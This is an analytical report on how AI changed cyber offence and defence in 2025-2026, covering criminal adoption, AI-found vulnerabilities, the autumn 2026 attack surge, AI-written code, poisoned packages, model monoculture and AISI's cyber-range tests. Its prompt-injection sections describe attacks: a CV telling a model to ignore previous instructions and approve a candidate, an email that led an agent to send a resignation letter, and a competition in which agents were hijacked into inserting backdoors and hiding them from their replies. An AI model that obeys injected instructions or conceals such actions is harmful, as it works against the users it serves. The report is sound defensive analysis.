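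Counting mentions probably understates AI use. A fraudster can write letters with a chatbot without telling anyone, and the search probably missed people who just wrote "AI". New methods could spread quickly from the hacking community to the others, because the 8.8% of users who were active in at least three stages wrote nearly half of all posts and comments.

Companies that sell protection against cybercrime disagree about how fast criminals have adopted AI. Group-IB calls the adoption "strikingly fast", but its figures are weak evidence of rapid growth. They show 298,231 replies to posts about AI on criminal forums in 2025, slightly fewer than at the peak in 2023. Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026) is closer to the academic studies. It reports that criminals mostly use AI to speed up routine tasks and have been slower than expected to adopt fully autonomous hacking.

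### What AI companies have caught

AI companies see a different group of attackers, including some who would never discuss their work on an open forum. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Most of these users wanted help preparing an attack. 69% used Claude to develop tools such as malware, but only 6.5% used it to move between machines inside a network they had broken into.

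The share of accounts that Anthropic rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. The rating combines how threatening the user seems, how much the model contributed and how much harm was done or could have been. It does not measure how many attacks succeeded. Guru and colleagues included only accounts they knew enough about to classify, and they acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise.

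By the summer of 2026 some attackers were delegating whole operations to AI agents. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes cases from December 2025 to August 2026. In most of them, agents carried out or coordinated the attack, while people chose the targets and reviewed what the agents had stolen. In one case, suspected members of an extortion group used agents to do nearly all the work of breaking into a software supplier and stealing data that belonged to about 200 of its customers.

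In another case, spies whom Anthropic links to Russia used AI agents to test their malware against security products and rewrite it until the products no longer detected it. Defenders used to gain time when they learned to recognise an attacker's tools, because the attacker had to build new ones by hand. Automation could almost eliminate that delay.

Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* describes the first time the company saw an attacker with a zero-day exploit that it believes AI helped to develop. The attackers were criminals who planned to use the exploit widely, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026), but their own mistakes probably hindered them. Google reported the flaw to the software's maker, which released a patch.

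These cases are compatible with the forum studies. Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel misuse, not typical examples, and Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that open forums reveal little about invitation-only groups and larger organisations. Most criminals may have been slow to adopt AI while a few moved quickly. Those few can still do a great deal of damage, as when 200 companies were exposed through a single supplier.

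Anthropic found no malicious cyber operations that used its Mythos-class models, which have additional safeguards. This is mildly encouraging for people who want to restrict the strongest models, but the company can only monitor its own services.

### What defenders found and fixed

Well-funded defenders had the strongest tools first. Project Glasswing's partners, including Apple, the security company CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation, could search their own code with Mythos Preview before attackers had anything comparable. Ee and Kraprayoon describe a broader approach by OpenAI, which offered qualified defenders different levels of access to a version of GPT-5.4 for cybersecurity.

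The searches found many vulnerabilities, including the more than 10,000 that Glasswing's participants found. The British government tried frontier models on its own networks in a pilot called Project DROMOS, which officials planned to run for four weeks and then extended to live systems. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that the pilot found hundreds of potential security problems, some of them critical.

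Software makers have also been fixing flaws at a record rate. Richard Horne, who heads Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said in early November that developers had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in the previous month in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs most of the world's servers and, through Android, most of its phones. He added that major technology companies were now fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update. Horne credited AI with making it faster to find and fix flaws, but did not say how many of the kernel flaws AI had found or how many were serious.

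Neither the Glasswing count nor the Linux count measures how many machines received the fixes. The companies that distribute Linux have to include each fix in their own versions before most owners can install it, and organisations were already falling behind on installing fixes in 2025.

Defenders can avoid some of this work by proving that a program is free of a whole class of flaws. A proof covers every input within stated limits, while ordinary testing covers only the inputs tried. Another program checks each step of the proof, so nobody has to trust whoever wrote the proof. Until recently, such proofs took too much labor for most software. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

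On 22 October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checked proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after patching bugs it had found. Libraries are code that many programs share, so securing one can protect a lot of software. The proofs for one library, used with RISC-V chips, show that single-threaded test programs built from it cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size.

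This is probably the clearest case of AI giving defenders something that was previously too expensive for them and that has no obvious equivalent for attackers. But each proof covers only the properties and conditions in its specification. A program proved free of memory errors can still let the wrong person log in. A proof also doesn't protect an organisation that runs an older version of the library or has left a password where anyone could find it.

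### Why finding flaws outran fixing them

AI can search code for flaws continuously, but developers have to check that each flaw is real, decide how serious it is, write a fix and test that the fix does not break anything else. Ee and Kraprayoon think that AI has so far sped up discovery much more than these later steps.

AI can write patches faster, but developers and administrators still need to test them. In 2024 a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software disabled computers the software was meant to protect, disrupting airports around the world.

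Ee and Kraprayoon compare the result to hospitals that were overwhelmed in the Covid-19 pandemic because patients arrived faster than staff could treat them. Software flaws can pile up in the same way. Suppose, with invented figures, that a team receives 90 reports of flaws a month and can fix 100. AI then triples the reports to 270 and helps the team fix 150. The backlog now grows by 120 a month and reaches 720 after six months. If reports then fell back to 90 a month and the team kept fixing 150, it would need another year to clear the backlog.

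A team can reduce the danger by fixing the worst flaws first. But it has to work out which those are, and attackers who also have AI may find some of the other flaws before the team fixes them. As in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, the number of newly found flaws should eventually fall if developers do not keep adding new ones.

For many organisations, the backlog long predates AI. NCSC's *Cyber chief* blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations with weaknesses that AI can now uncover. Some keep using systems that the manufacturer no longer supports, and others put off upgrades to save money. Finding another flaw in a system that nobody will ever patch does not help its owner much, unless the discovery persuades them to replace the system.

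### Why defenders cannot hand over as much to AI

In September 2026, Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, offered a more general explanation for defenders' slower progress. The NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* begins with security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers' problems are technical, while defenders' are political.

Martin (2026) writes in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that an attacker's agent can easily tell whether an exploit has worked. A failed attempt usually has few consequences, so the agent can keep trying until one succeeds. AI agents are good at tasks with such clear feedback, which defence often lacks. If nobody breaks in after a company changes its security settings, the change may have worked, or nobody may have tried.

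Defenders also risk disrupting the systems they protect. A patch might cut off staff who work remotely, or a new firewall rule might stop the company from taking orders. Chismon notes that some directors would see little difference between an attack that shuts down the company's computers and a security measure that does the same. Defenders, unlike attackers, are responsible to the company for such disruption, so someone has to weigh each risky action and answer for the result. This limits how much of the work an agent can take over.

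Chismon advises organisations to start with low-risk uses, such as having AI summarise reports of new threats for human analysts. For riskier uses, they should consider how many systems an action would affect, how much harm it could do, how critical the systems are, how predictable the result is and whether anyone could reverse it. By these criteria, an agent that briefly isolates one laptop is less risky than one that changes settings across a hospital. Chismon considers making autonomous defence safe enough for wider use an unsolved research problem, and says organisations should not wait for a solution.

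The argument is strongest for running networks and weaker for writing software. A developer can run a proposed patch through thousands of tests on a copy of the program without endangering anyone, and a machine-checked proof gives feedback as clear as any an attacker gets. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, written with the NCSC, recommends that defenders also use AI to strengthen systems in advance and to detect threats. Software companies can therefore delegate more of their defence to AI than hospitals can. A small hospital may be unable to afford an employee to approve each action.

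The NCSC was more optimistic in its annual report six weeks later. It expected defenders to keep a structural advantage because they control their own systems, can monitor them closely and can decide what counts as normal behaviour. But it warned that this advantage was "not a given" and would require investment and disciplined adoption. These positions are compatible if AI helps attackers more in the short term and defenders more once they have learned to use it safely.

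To speed this up, the British government has allocated £60 million to the first phase of Cyber Shield, a national network of AI agents that will initially detect and block attacks. A further £70 million will fund a centre that uses AI to look for vulnerabilities across the economy. Such a centre could examine organisations that would never do so themselves, but those organisations would still have to fix whatever it found.

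### The attacks of autumn 2026

For most of 2026, defenders saw many more software flaws but not many more attacks. By 21 September, when Chismon's post appeared, software makers had been issuing patches at record rates for months without a comparable rise in attacks. On 3 November the NCSC still said that exploitation of flaws had not risen as fast as their discovery. But Horne warned of a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents over the coming months.

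Three weeks later, on 24 November, the NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* reported that the rise had already begun, with a marked increase since September in AI-assisted attacks on organisations in several sectors. According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, the attackers were using software that security professionals had built for red-teaming, which lets AI agents carry out an attack step by step. They combined it with cheap, capable open models or with illegally resold access to commercial ones.

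The two NCSC statements seem inconsistent, possibly because they concern different things. The first compared exploitation of software flaws with the surge in their discovery. The second covered attacks through any weakness, including forgotten passwords and poorly protected connections between systems. Investigators can also take weeks to establish how an attacker got in and whether AI was involved, so a trend in September's attacks might not have been visible until November.

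Other countries saw signs of the same rise. According to Nippon.com, Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. That same month, attackers compromised the European Commission, reportedly with one of the tools the NCSC describes. The FBI had warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups were using that tool. On 5 December, Newsweek reported a further FBI warning that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October.

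None of these sources proves on its own that AI caused more harm. The NCSC counted attacks that used AI, and that number would rise even if the same criminals had switched from older tools and broken into no more organisations. The Japanese figures avoid this problem because they cover all breaches through unauthorised access, but they do not show how many involved AI, although observers think many did. A single break-in at a supplier could also lead dozens of its customers to file reports. Together, the sources still make a real increase likely, because breach reports in Japan jumped to more than four times the spring's monthly level in about half a month, just as British investigators were seeing more attackers use AI.

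### Familiar weaknesses and cheap tools

The attackers used no new weaknesses, and the NCSC says organisations could have prevented nearly all of what it saw by following established good practice. The tools are also "noisy", meaning they try so many things that a defender who is watching can easily detect them. One reassuring interpretation is that AI has mainly exposed organisations that were neglecting their security, and that the remedy is the one experts have recommended for years.

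But the organisations had been neglecting it for years, and attackers had left many of them alone. A forgotten password might once have gone unnoticed for a long time because no skilled person would spend days looking for it. An agent can find it in minutes, learn from each failure and move on to the next organisation with little effort. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) makes the broader point that AI is unlikely to change what attackers want, but is highly likely to make them faster, more efficient and able to operate on a larger scale.

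Good practice can therefore protect each organisation that adopts it while society as a whole becomes less safe. Suppose one organisation in ten has a serious but preventable weakness. An attacker who can examine 20 organisations a month by hand finds two victims. With agents, the same attacker examines 2,000 and finds 200. Even if nine-tenths of the weak organisations fixed their problems, the attacker would find 20 victims a month, ten times as many as by hand. The NCSC also expects that future tools may be quieter, which would make the remaining attacks harder to notice.

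Wide availability contributed to the attacks because people could download both the testing tools and the models, and no provider could cut off those who ran the models themselves. The timing fits the release of GLM-5.3 in August, but the NCSC did not say which models the attackers used, and the tools may have improved or become better known at the same time. Some attackers also used stolen or resold access to closed models, so open weights were not the only cause.

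Defenders can use the same tools on their own networks, as they do with Metasploit. According to a commentary published by RUSI, a British defence research institute, AI hacking tools are likely to become standard for both attackers and defenders too, after a period when they expose some organisations that cannot respond in time. The autumn attacks look like the start of that period. How long it lasts depends on organisations that have never had a security team to run such tools and did not adopt the earlier ones either.

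These events also change the result of Saxe's test. Saxe took the absence of a surge in breaches by June 2026 as a sign that attackers already had enough ways to break in. June was too early to run the test, because the surge now seems to have come a few months later, once capable models were cheap and widely available.

Saxe was nevertheless partly right. The attackers of autumn 2026 had plenty of old weaknesses to use, so they did not need zero-days. They had lacked labour, which AI supplied to them as well as to defenders, and they could use it without board approval or risk to their own systems.

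The autumn attacks strengthen the case for checking who uses a model and stopping the resale of accounts. They give less support to withholding the newest models from the thousands of corporate security teams Saxe mentions, because attackers managed with cheaper models and those teams now have more to fix.

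## New weaknesses that AI adoption creates

The attackers of autumn 2026 mostly used weaknesses that organisations had before they adopted AI. Adoption adds new ones, because a company may now have an assistant that reads its email, code that none of its staff wrote, and AI components that thousands of other companies also use. Wide use of AI makes society more resilient only if it prevents more harm than attackers can do through these new weaknesses.

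### Prompt injection

A language model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as a single stream of text. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in that material and the model follows them. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score job applications. An applicant hides text in a CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate, and the model may do so.

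David C, a technical director at the NCSC, contrasts prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack on databases. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into an ordinary field on a web page, and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this with "parameterised queries", which specify in advance which part of a request is data, so the database never treats it as a command. A language model has no such barrier, because it predicts the next token (a word or part of one) from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. Developers can train a model to put its user's instructions first, or label outside text as data, but these measures only make an attack less likely to work. David C therefore thinks developers may never eliminate prompt injection as they can SQL injection.

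OpenAI came to a similar conclusion about Atlas, its web browser with a built-in agent. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) says that prompt injection, like online scams, is unlikely ever to disappear, and acknowledges that the agent gives attackers more to attack. In one demonstration, a malicious email contained instructions for the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email and sent the resignation letter.

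OpenAI found this attack by training an AI model to attack the agent. The attacking model could test each idea on a simulated agent, read the agent's private reasoning and revise the attack. It found strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's human red-teaming or in outside reports. OpenAI then trained a more resistant version of the agent and sent it to every Atlas user. The improvement came from a deliberate search rather than from seeing customers harmed, but it reached users quickly because they all used the same product.

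Criminals gain from every additional AI agent because they can attack many at once instead of choosing one victim. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its Fable 5.1 model points out that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes and hijack every agent that is vulnerable to it. But sending so many copies makes the attack easier to notice, and an email provider that spots one copy can block the rest.

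### How often injections succeed

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models. Participants had to make an agent do something harmful, such as insert a backdoor into a program, and in most scenarios also keep any sign of it out of the agent's final reply. About 3% of attempts (8,648) succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and more capable models were not reliably harder to hijack.

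Participants could read the conversation they were attacking and knew which action to trigger. Real attackers rarely know this much, so Dziemian and colleagues treat their results as an upper limit for single-step attacks. But successes continued at a steady rate throughout the competition, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas.

Some newer models are much more resistant. Gray Swan, the company that ran the competition, has turned the attacks that worked on several models into a benchmark. According to Anthropic, an attacker with 15 attempts had a 1.0% chance of success against Fable 5.1 in September 2026. The chance was 9.2% for the best model from another developer, and between 24% and 53% for most of the rest.

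Cross (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol scored 97.13% for resisting indirect injections in the company's own evaluation. If each attempt had an independent 2.87% chance of success, at least one of 15 attempts would succeed about 35% of the time. The two tests used different attacks, so this is only a rough comparison.

A low failure rate on a prompt injection benchmark may mainly show that a model resists older attacks. The Decoder suggested that Claude Opus 5 might have solved prompt injection for browser agents, after no attack succeeded in 129 test scenarios, and gave its failure rate after 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark as 2.0%. By September, Anthropic was reporting 4.8% for the same model on an updated benchmark with hundreds of new attacks.

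The table below shows how much the results for Fable 5.1 depend on the attacker. In the last three tests, the attacker was an AI system that Gray Swan had trained on the test scenarios, and it had 200 attempts at each one.

| Test of Fable 5.1 | Attempts that succeeded without extra safeguards | With extra safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Browsing, with attacks developed on an older model | 2.64% | 0% |
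| Controlling a computer's screen and mouse | 0.07% | 0.07% |
| Coding | 9.26% | 2.05% |
| Coding, with a stronger attacker | 56.87% | 12.80% |

Even with the safeguards on, the stronger attacker succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 coding scenarios. Anthropic considers this a stress test, because a real attacker could not practise on the target and would risk discovery by trying 200 times.

Fable 5.1's poor coding results come from a safeguard against misuse, which apparently left ordinary customers easier to attack. Anthropic screens requests and passes those that look like risky cybersecurity work to an older model, Opus 4.8. In the stronger test, Opus 4.8 received about 64% of requests, and every successful attack was on that model. None worked on the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 handled itself.

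The most reliable remedy is to limit what a hijacked agent can do. David C recommends a rule, proposed in an online discussion, that an agent processing someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. An agent reading email from strangers could not then send money or open private files. The rule works even if the model is completely fooled, but it also prevents agents from doing much of what people want them for. Filters that block known phrases are much weaker because attackers can keep rewording their instructions.

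OpenAI advises users to give agents narrow tasks and to keep them logged out of accounts they do not need. This relies on individual users being careful, which has a poor record against phishing. Protections built into products reach more users. Anthropic, for example, has made its strongest set of safeguards the default in its coding agent. A company that builds its own agent on top of a model has to design such safeguards itself, and its developers may not know that they need to.

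### AI-written code

Models learn to program from public code, which contains many insecure examples, and are usually geared toward producing working programs. A program can work perfectly for honest users and still let an attacker in. The person who asked for it may not be able to spot the flaw, especially if they never learned to program and can do it only with an AI assistant.

In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2023), Perry and colleagues gave 47 people security-related programming tasks and let some of them use an early AI assistant. Those with the assistant wrote less secure code than those without it, yet were more likely to believe their code was secure. People who trusted the assistant less and took more care over their requests wrote more secure code. The model tested is long obsolete, but the overconfidence may persist with newer models because it comes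 from the user.

In 2025 the security company Veracode tested more than 100 models on 80 coding tasks, each with a secure and an insecure solution, and 45% of the resulting code contained a security flaw. Newer models wrote code that worked more often but was no more secure. Veracode chose tasks meant to elicit mistakes and did not mention security in the instructions, so the 45% figure can't be applied to all AI-written code.

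CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, examined 470 changes to open-source projects later that year. It found about 1.7 times as many problems in changes written with AI as in those written by people. The changes came from real work rather than a test, but people may use AI for different kinds of changes than they write themselves. Many of the problems were also unrelated to security, and both companies profit when customers worry about AI-written code.

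AI can remove flaws as well as add them. In the 2025 final of the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA, automated systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used software and patched 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. The average cost was about $150 a task, which many small companies could afford. Since then, defensive programmes have used stronger models to find thousands more flaws.

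Whether a company's software gets safer depends on how much code it writes and how well it checks that code. Suppose a team's programmers introduce 100 flaws a year and reviewers catch half of them, so 50 reach customers. If the team writes twice as much code with AI, and each change has 1.7 times as many flaws, it introduces 340 flaws a year. Reviewers then have to catch 85% of them to keep the number reaching customers at about 50. An AI reviewer might manage this, but a tired human reviewer with twice as much code to read probably would not.

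A remedy therefore exists, and large software companies have good reason to use it. It will spread more slowly among people who have no review process to add it to, such as someone who builds a booking system for their clinic in an afternoon. Developers of coding tools could help these people most by running security checks automatically, before the user sees the program.

### Poisoned tools and add-ons

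Most programs rely on packages, ready-made components that developers download from public collections. AI models sometimes recommend packages that do not exist. *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen and colleagues, 2025) examined 576,000 code samples from 16 models. About 5% of the packages recommended by commercial models did not exist, compared with about 22% for open models. Many of the invented names appeared repeatedly. An attacker can register such a name, fill the package with malware and wait for models to recommend it.

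Genuine packages can be dangerous too. LiteLLM is a popular component that lets a program use models from many companies, so it often has access to the passwords and keys for all of them. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions that searched a victim's computer for passwords, cloud accounts and cryptocurrency wallets. They had obtained LiteLLM's publishing credentials by first compromising Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's developers used.

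The poisoned versions were available for about 46 minutes. Daniel Hnyk, of the forecasting company FutureSearch, counted 46,996 downloads in that time, although many were automated and one organisation may account for several. He also found 2,337 other packages that depended on LiteLLM, 88% of which allowed the poisoned versions to be installed. People could therefore have installed the malware without having heard of LiteLLM. One of the first people to discover the malware had received it through an add-on for a coding assistant, and noticed only because a bug in the malware crashed the computer.

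Add-ons for AI agents are even easier to abuse. OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent that became popular in early 2026, lets users install "skills", which are bundles of instructions and code that anyone can publish. In February the security company Koi checked all 2,857 skills in OpenClaw's main marketplace and found 341 malicious ones, almost all from a single campaign. Many came with instructions to first install another program, which stole passwords. The marketplace soon began scanning skills for malware. This helps against known malicious programs, but a skill can also do harm with a few sentences of plain English, which are as hard to filter as any other prompt injection.

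Developers can protect themselves from many poisoned packages by waiting a few days before installing a new version. Anyone who had waited one day would have avoided the malicious versions of LiteLLM. But waiting also delays security fixes, which attackers can now turn into exploits very quickly. The sensible compromise is to install urgent fixes at once and let everything else wait, but someone has to work out which fixes are urgent. Large companies can pay for this service, but small ones depend on whether their suppliers pay for it.

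### Dependence on a few models

LiteLLM exposed many organisations because they had all installed it. AI models can do this on a larger scale, since millions of organisations use the same few models.

Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan analysed the general problem in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021). In their model, companies take turns hiring from the same applicants. Each company can rank the applicants using its own judgement or a more accurate algorithm that is available to all of them. Each may do best to choose the algorithm, but when they all do, the average quality of the people they hire can fall. This is because a good applicant whom the algorithm ranks too low is ranked too low at every company, whereas a company using its own judgement might have recognised that applicant.

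Their model leaves out attackers, who make monoculture more dangerous. Imagine 1,000 organisations with email filters that each miss 5% of attacks. If the filters err independently, an attack sent to all 1,000 typically gets into about 50. If they all use the same filter, one attack in 20 gets into every organisation and the rest are blocked, so the average is still 50. But an attacker who can buy a copy of the shared filter will test attacks on it until one works, after about 20 tries, and send only that one.

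Buying AI models from different companies gives less variety than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On questions with four options, models that picked wrong answers at random would agree only a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models tended to make more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. An organisation that has one model check another's code should therefore expect both to miss some of the same errors.

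The hijacking competition had a similar result for security. Dziemian and colleagues identified general attack strategies that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on several families of models. But the models shared only some weaknesses. The researchers also published 95 attacks that beat Alibaba's Qwen model but no closed model, and choosing a different supplier would have stopped those.

Even models that make different mistakes may fail together if they depend on the same infrastructure. On 18 November 2025, a faulty configuration file at Cloudflare made ChatGPT, Claude and many other websites unreachable for many people at the same time. A company that paid for one of these AI services as a backup for the other would have lost both, though most traffic recovered within a few hours. Governments can also interrupt a service, as the US government did with Anthropic's most advanced models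 in June 2026.

Such interruptions matter more as people hand over essential work to AI. A marketing department can wait a few hours for its chatbot, but a hospital that uses AI to watch its network for intruders needs a backup during the interruption. The staff who used to do this work may have left or lost practice. The remedy is to rehearse working without the service. Because rehearsals take time every year and have no visible benefit until an interruption happens, many organisations will be tempted to skip them.

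Shared systems also have an advantage, because a single fix can reach everyone, as with automatic browser updates. If the supplier of the filter shared by the 1,000 organisations in the earlier example corrects a flaw for all of them after one day, their combined exposure is 1,000 days. With separate filters, only 50 are vulnerable to the same attack, but if each takes 30 days to deal with it, their combined exposure is 1,500 days. The shared filter is safer in this case, but would be worse if the supplier took three days.

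Most organisations are therefore probably safer with a well-run shared service than with a system they maintain badly themselves. But fast updates do not help when the supplier's own update is the problem, as it was with LiteLLM. In such cases, organisations need a safeguard that does not depend on the supplier, such as offline backups.

### Maintainers flooded with reports

Some of the burden of AI adoption falls on people who never chose it. A small team led by the programmer Daniel Stenberg maintains curl, a free tool for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. From 2019, the project paid people who reported security flaws. This worked well until chatbots made it easy to write expert-looking reports of flaws that did not exist.

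A false report takes a minute to generate, but several team members may each spend an hour or more establishing that it is false. Stenberg wrote that more than 15% of reports used to describe real vulnerabilities, and that fewer than 5% did in 2025. If each report takes three person-hours to check, finding one real vulnerability used to take at most 20 hours and took at least 60 in 2025. An attacker could produce the same effect on purpose, hiding a real warning among hundreds of false ones.

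The project first asked people who reported flaws to declare whether they had used AI, and threatened to ban those who sent in nonsense. At the end of January 2026 it stopped paying for reports, to remove the incentive to send in many in the hope that one was right. People who wanted to help could still report flaws, but some skilled researchers who depended on the payments may have turned to other projects.

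The problem was more the people who did not check AI's output than AI itself. In autumn 2025, a researcher who used AI tools carefully sent Stenberg a long list of possible bugs, which led to about 50 fixes. By April 2026, Stenberg reported far fewer worthless submissions, but so many good ones that they took hours every day. Better models had resolved the original complaint but increased the workload, because a real flaw needs a fix as well as a reply.

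Rule changes like curl's take little effort and other projects can copy them, but these changes don't provide people to write and test fixes. Projects could also ask anyone who reports a flaw to send a tested patch. AI makes this more realistic, but a maintainer still has to read the patch. Companies that rely on such software could pay for the maintainer's time.

### Faults that fade and faults that grow

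SQL injection shows how long a new weakness can last. Security researchers described it in the 1990s, but David C recounts that attacks kept growing until around 2010, as many websites adopted databases and few protected them. A decade of break-ins led to safer defaults, and the flaw is now rare on websites. David C fears that prompt injection will cause a similar wave of breaches as companies add AI to most of their software.

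Several of the faults described here will probably fade in the same way. Invented packages, unscanned marketplaces and worthless bug reports come from young products or careless use, and correcting them doesn't require giving up much. Insecure code will probably fade too, if automatic checking improves faster than the amount of code grows.

Prompt injection is different because it has no known equivalent of the parameterised query. Developers have greatly reduced its success rate, but the total harm also depends on how many agents there are and what they can do, and both are increasing. More organisations also rely on a shared model or component as it becomes more useful, so each failure affects more of them, even though better engineering can make failures rarer.

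The timing of adoption therefore matters as well as its extent. A small hospital that waits until 2028 to install an AI agent may avoid the mistakes that early customers made. But it may then run that agent for ten years without updating it, as it does with its other equipment, long after attackers have learned how to hijack it.

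## Whether today's defences hold against stronger AI

A hospital that runs the same AI agent for ten years will face attackers whose models improve every few months. What people learn and install today makes society more resilient to future misuse only if it still protects them against those later models. Some defences keep working however good the attackers' models become, some work only while people keep improving them, and some stop working when the next model comes out.

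### Lasting, maintained and model-specific defences

A defence lasts if it removes a weakness. Once a developer has correctly fixed a flaw, even a stronger model can't exploit it. The machine-checked proofs for software libraries also hold against any future model, within their stated limits, and so do simpler measures such as disconnecting an old server from the internet.

Fixing flaws today helps against stronger models but does not make software safe from them. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, of which today's best model can find 60 and next year's will find those and 30 more. If the developer fixes the 60 now, next year's attackers will have 30 to find instead of 90. The developer will still need to find and fix those 30 before attackers use them.

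Some defences are less lasting than they look. Much of the internet's encryption seemed secure until unreleased AI models found weaknesses in some of it in 2026.

Maintained defences, such as software that detects intruders and safeguards that make a model refuse to help criminals, need constant improvement. When OpenAI tried to trick its own models into giving forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, up from 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But if each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, someone who made ten would have about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI also monitors accounts, so an attacker might not get ten attempts. Nobody can monitor an open-weight model this way, and users can remove its safeguards.

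Model-specific defences depend on quirks of current models, such as formulaic writing. One expert reader in Russell and colleagues' study caught nearly all the AI articles until OpenAI released a new kind of model, and then missed most of them.

Everyday use of AI mostly builds defences specific to today's models, because people learn how those models write and fail. Lasting defences come mainly from security work. The main exception is when an organisation replaces old systems to adopt AI, which also removes those systems' weaknesses.

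### The AI Security Institute's network tests

Britain's AI Security Institute has models attack simulated networks, called "cyber ranges", to measure how fast attackers' tools could improve. In April 2026 it reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The institute had deliberately left a way into the network. A later version of the model also broke into Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system, according to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

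The institute then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. It took five months to design, build and secure, and its builders did not deliberately add any vulnerabilities. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into it in every run they completed.

| Model | Simulated network | Successful runs |
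|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, earlier version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

The models were told only to take control of the Windows computers in the company's research division. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) gives a median of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Both models devised experiments and built their own tools, behaviour the institute had not seen in its earlier ranges. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected Zero Energy to hold "for a lot longer" (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest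 cyber test in five hours*).

The conditions favoured the models. The institute had turned off their safeguards, so the results are better evidence of what a criminal could do with an equally capable open-weight model than of what an ordinary OpenAI customer could do. The network had automated protection, but no person or AI was watching for intruders. A typical run lasted 15 hours, so an alert security team might have had time to intervene.

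A mistake in the network's settings also let the models reach internal systems from the start, though they had no passwords. The institute had switched off a Windows feature that protects stored credentials, because the feature did not work well in the simulation. The network's security updates dated from before September, so they were at least ten weeks old when the institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra in November, as they are at many real organisations.

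It is less clear whether the network's small size made the attack easier. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that a network with no cloud systems or real users has fewer ways in, but also less for an attacker to navigate. The institute calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling", because the models might do more with a bigger budget, better supporting software or human guidance.

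The difference between the April and December results is only a rough measure of progress, because the institute cannot say how much harder Zero Energy is than The Last Ones. Comparing models on the same network is more informative, although GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time or different instructions. Tests by the security company Irregular suggest fast but uneven progress. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the success rate on easy challenges involving real software and hardware rose from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% for GPT-6 Astra. On hard challenges it rose from 17% to 39%, and neither model solved any challenges at the top level.

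### The NCSC's response

On 1 December, the day the institute published its results, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) responded with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), by Peter Haigh (summarised in KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, 2026). The NCSC considers it possible, "perhaps likely", that the latest models can compromise some British company networks, particularly those that fall short of its recommended standards. It expects such attacks to be detectable, which helps only if someone is monitoring the network and can respond. It does not take the results as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

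The NCSC also says any cyber risk assessment from 2025 or earlier is now probably out of date. In 2025, a company might reasonably have tolerated a weakness because few attackers had the skill to exploit it, but that decision can become wrong even if nothing changes at the company.

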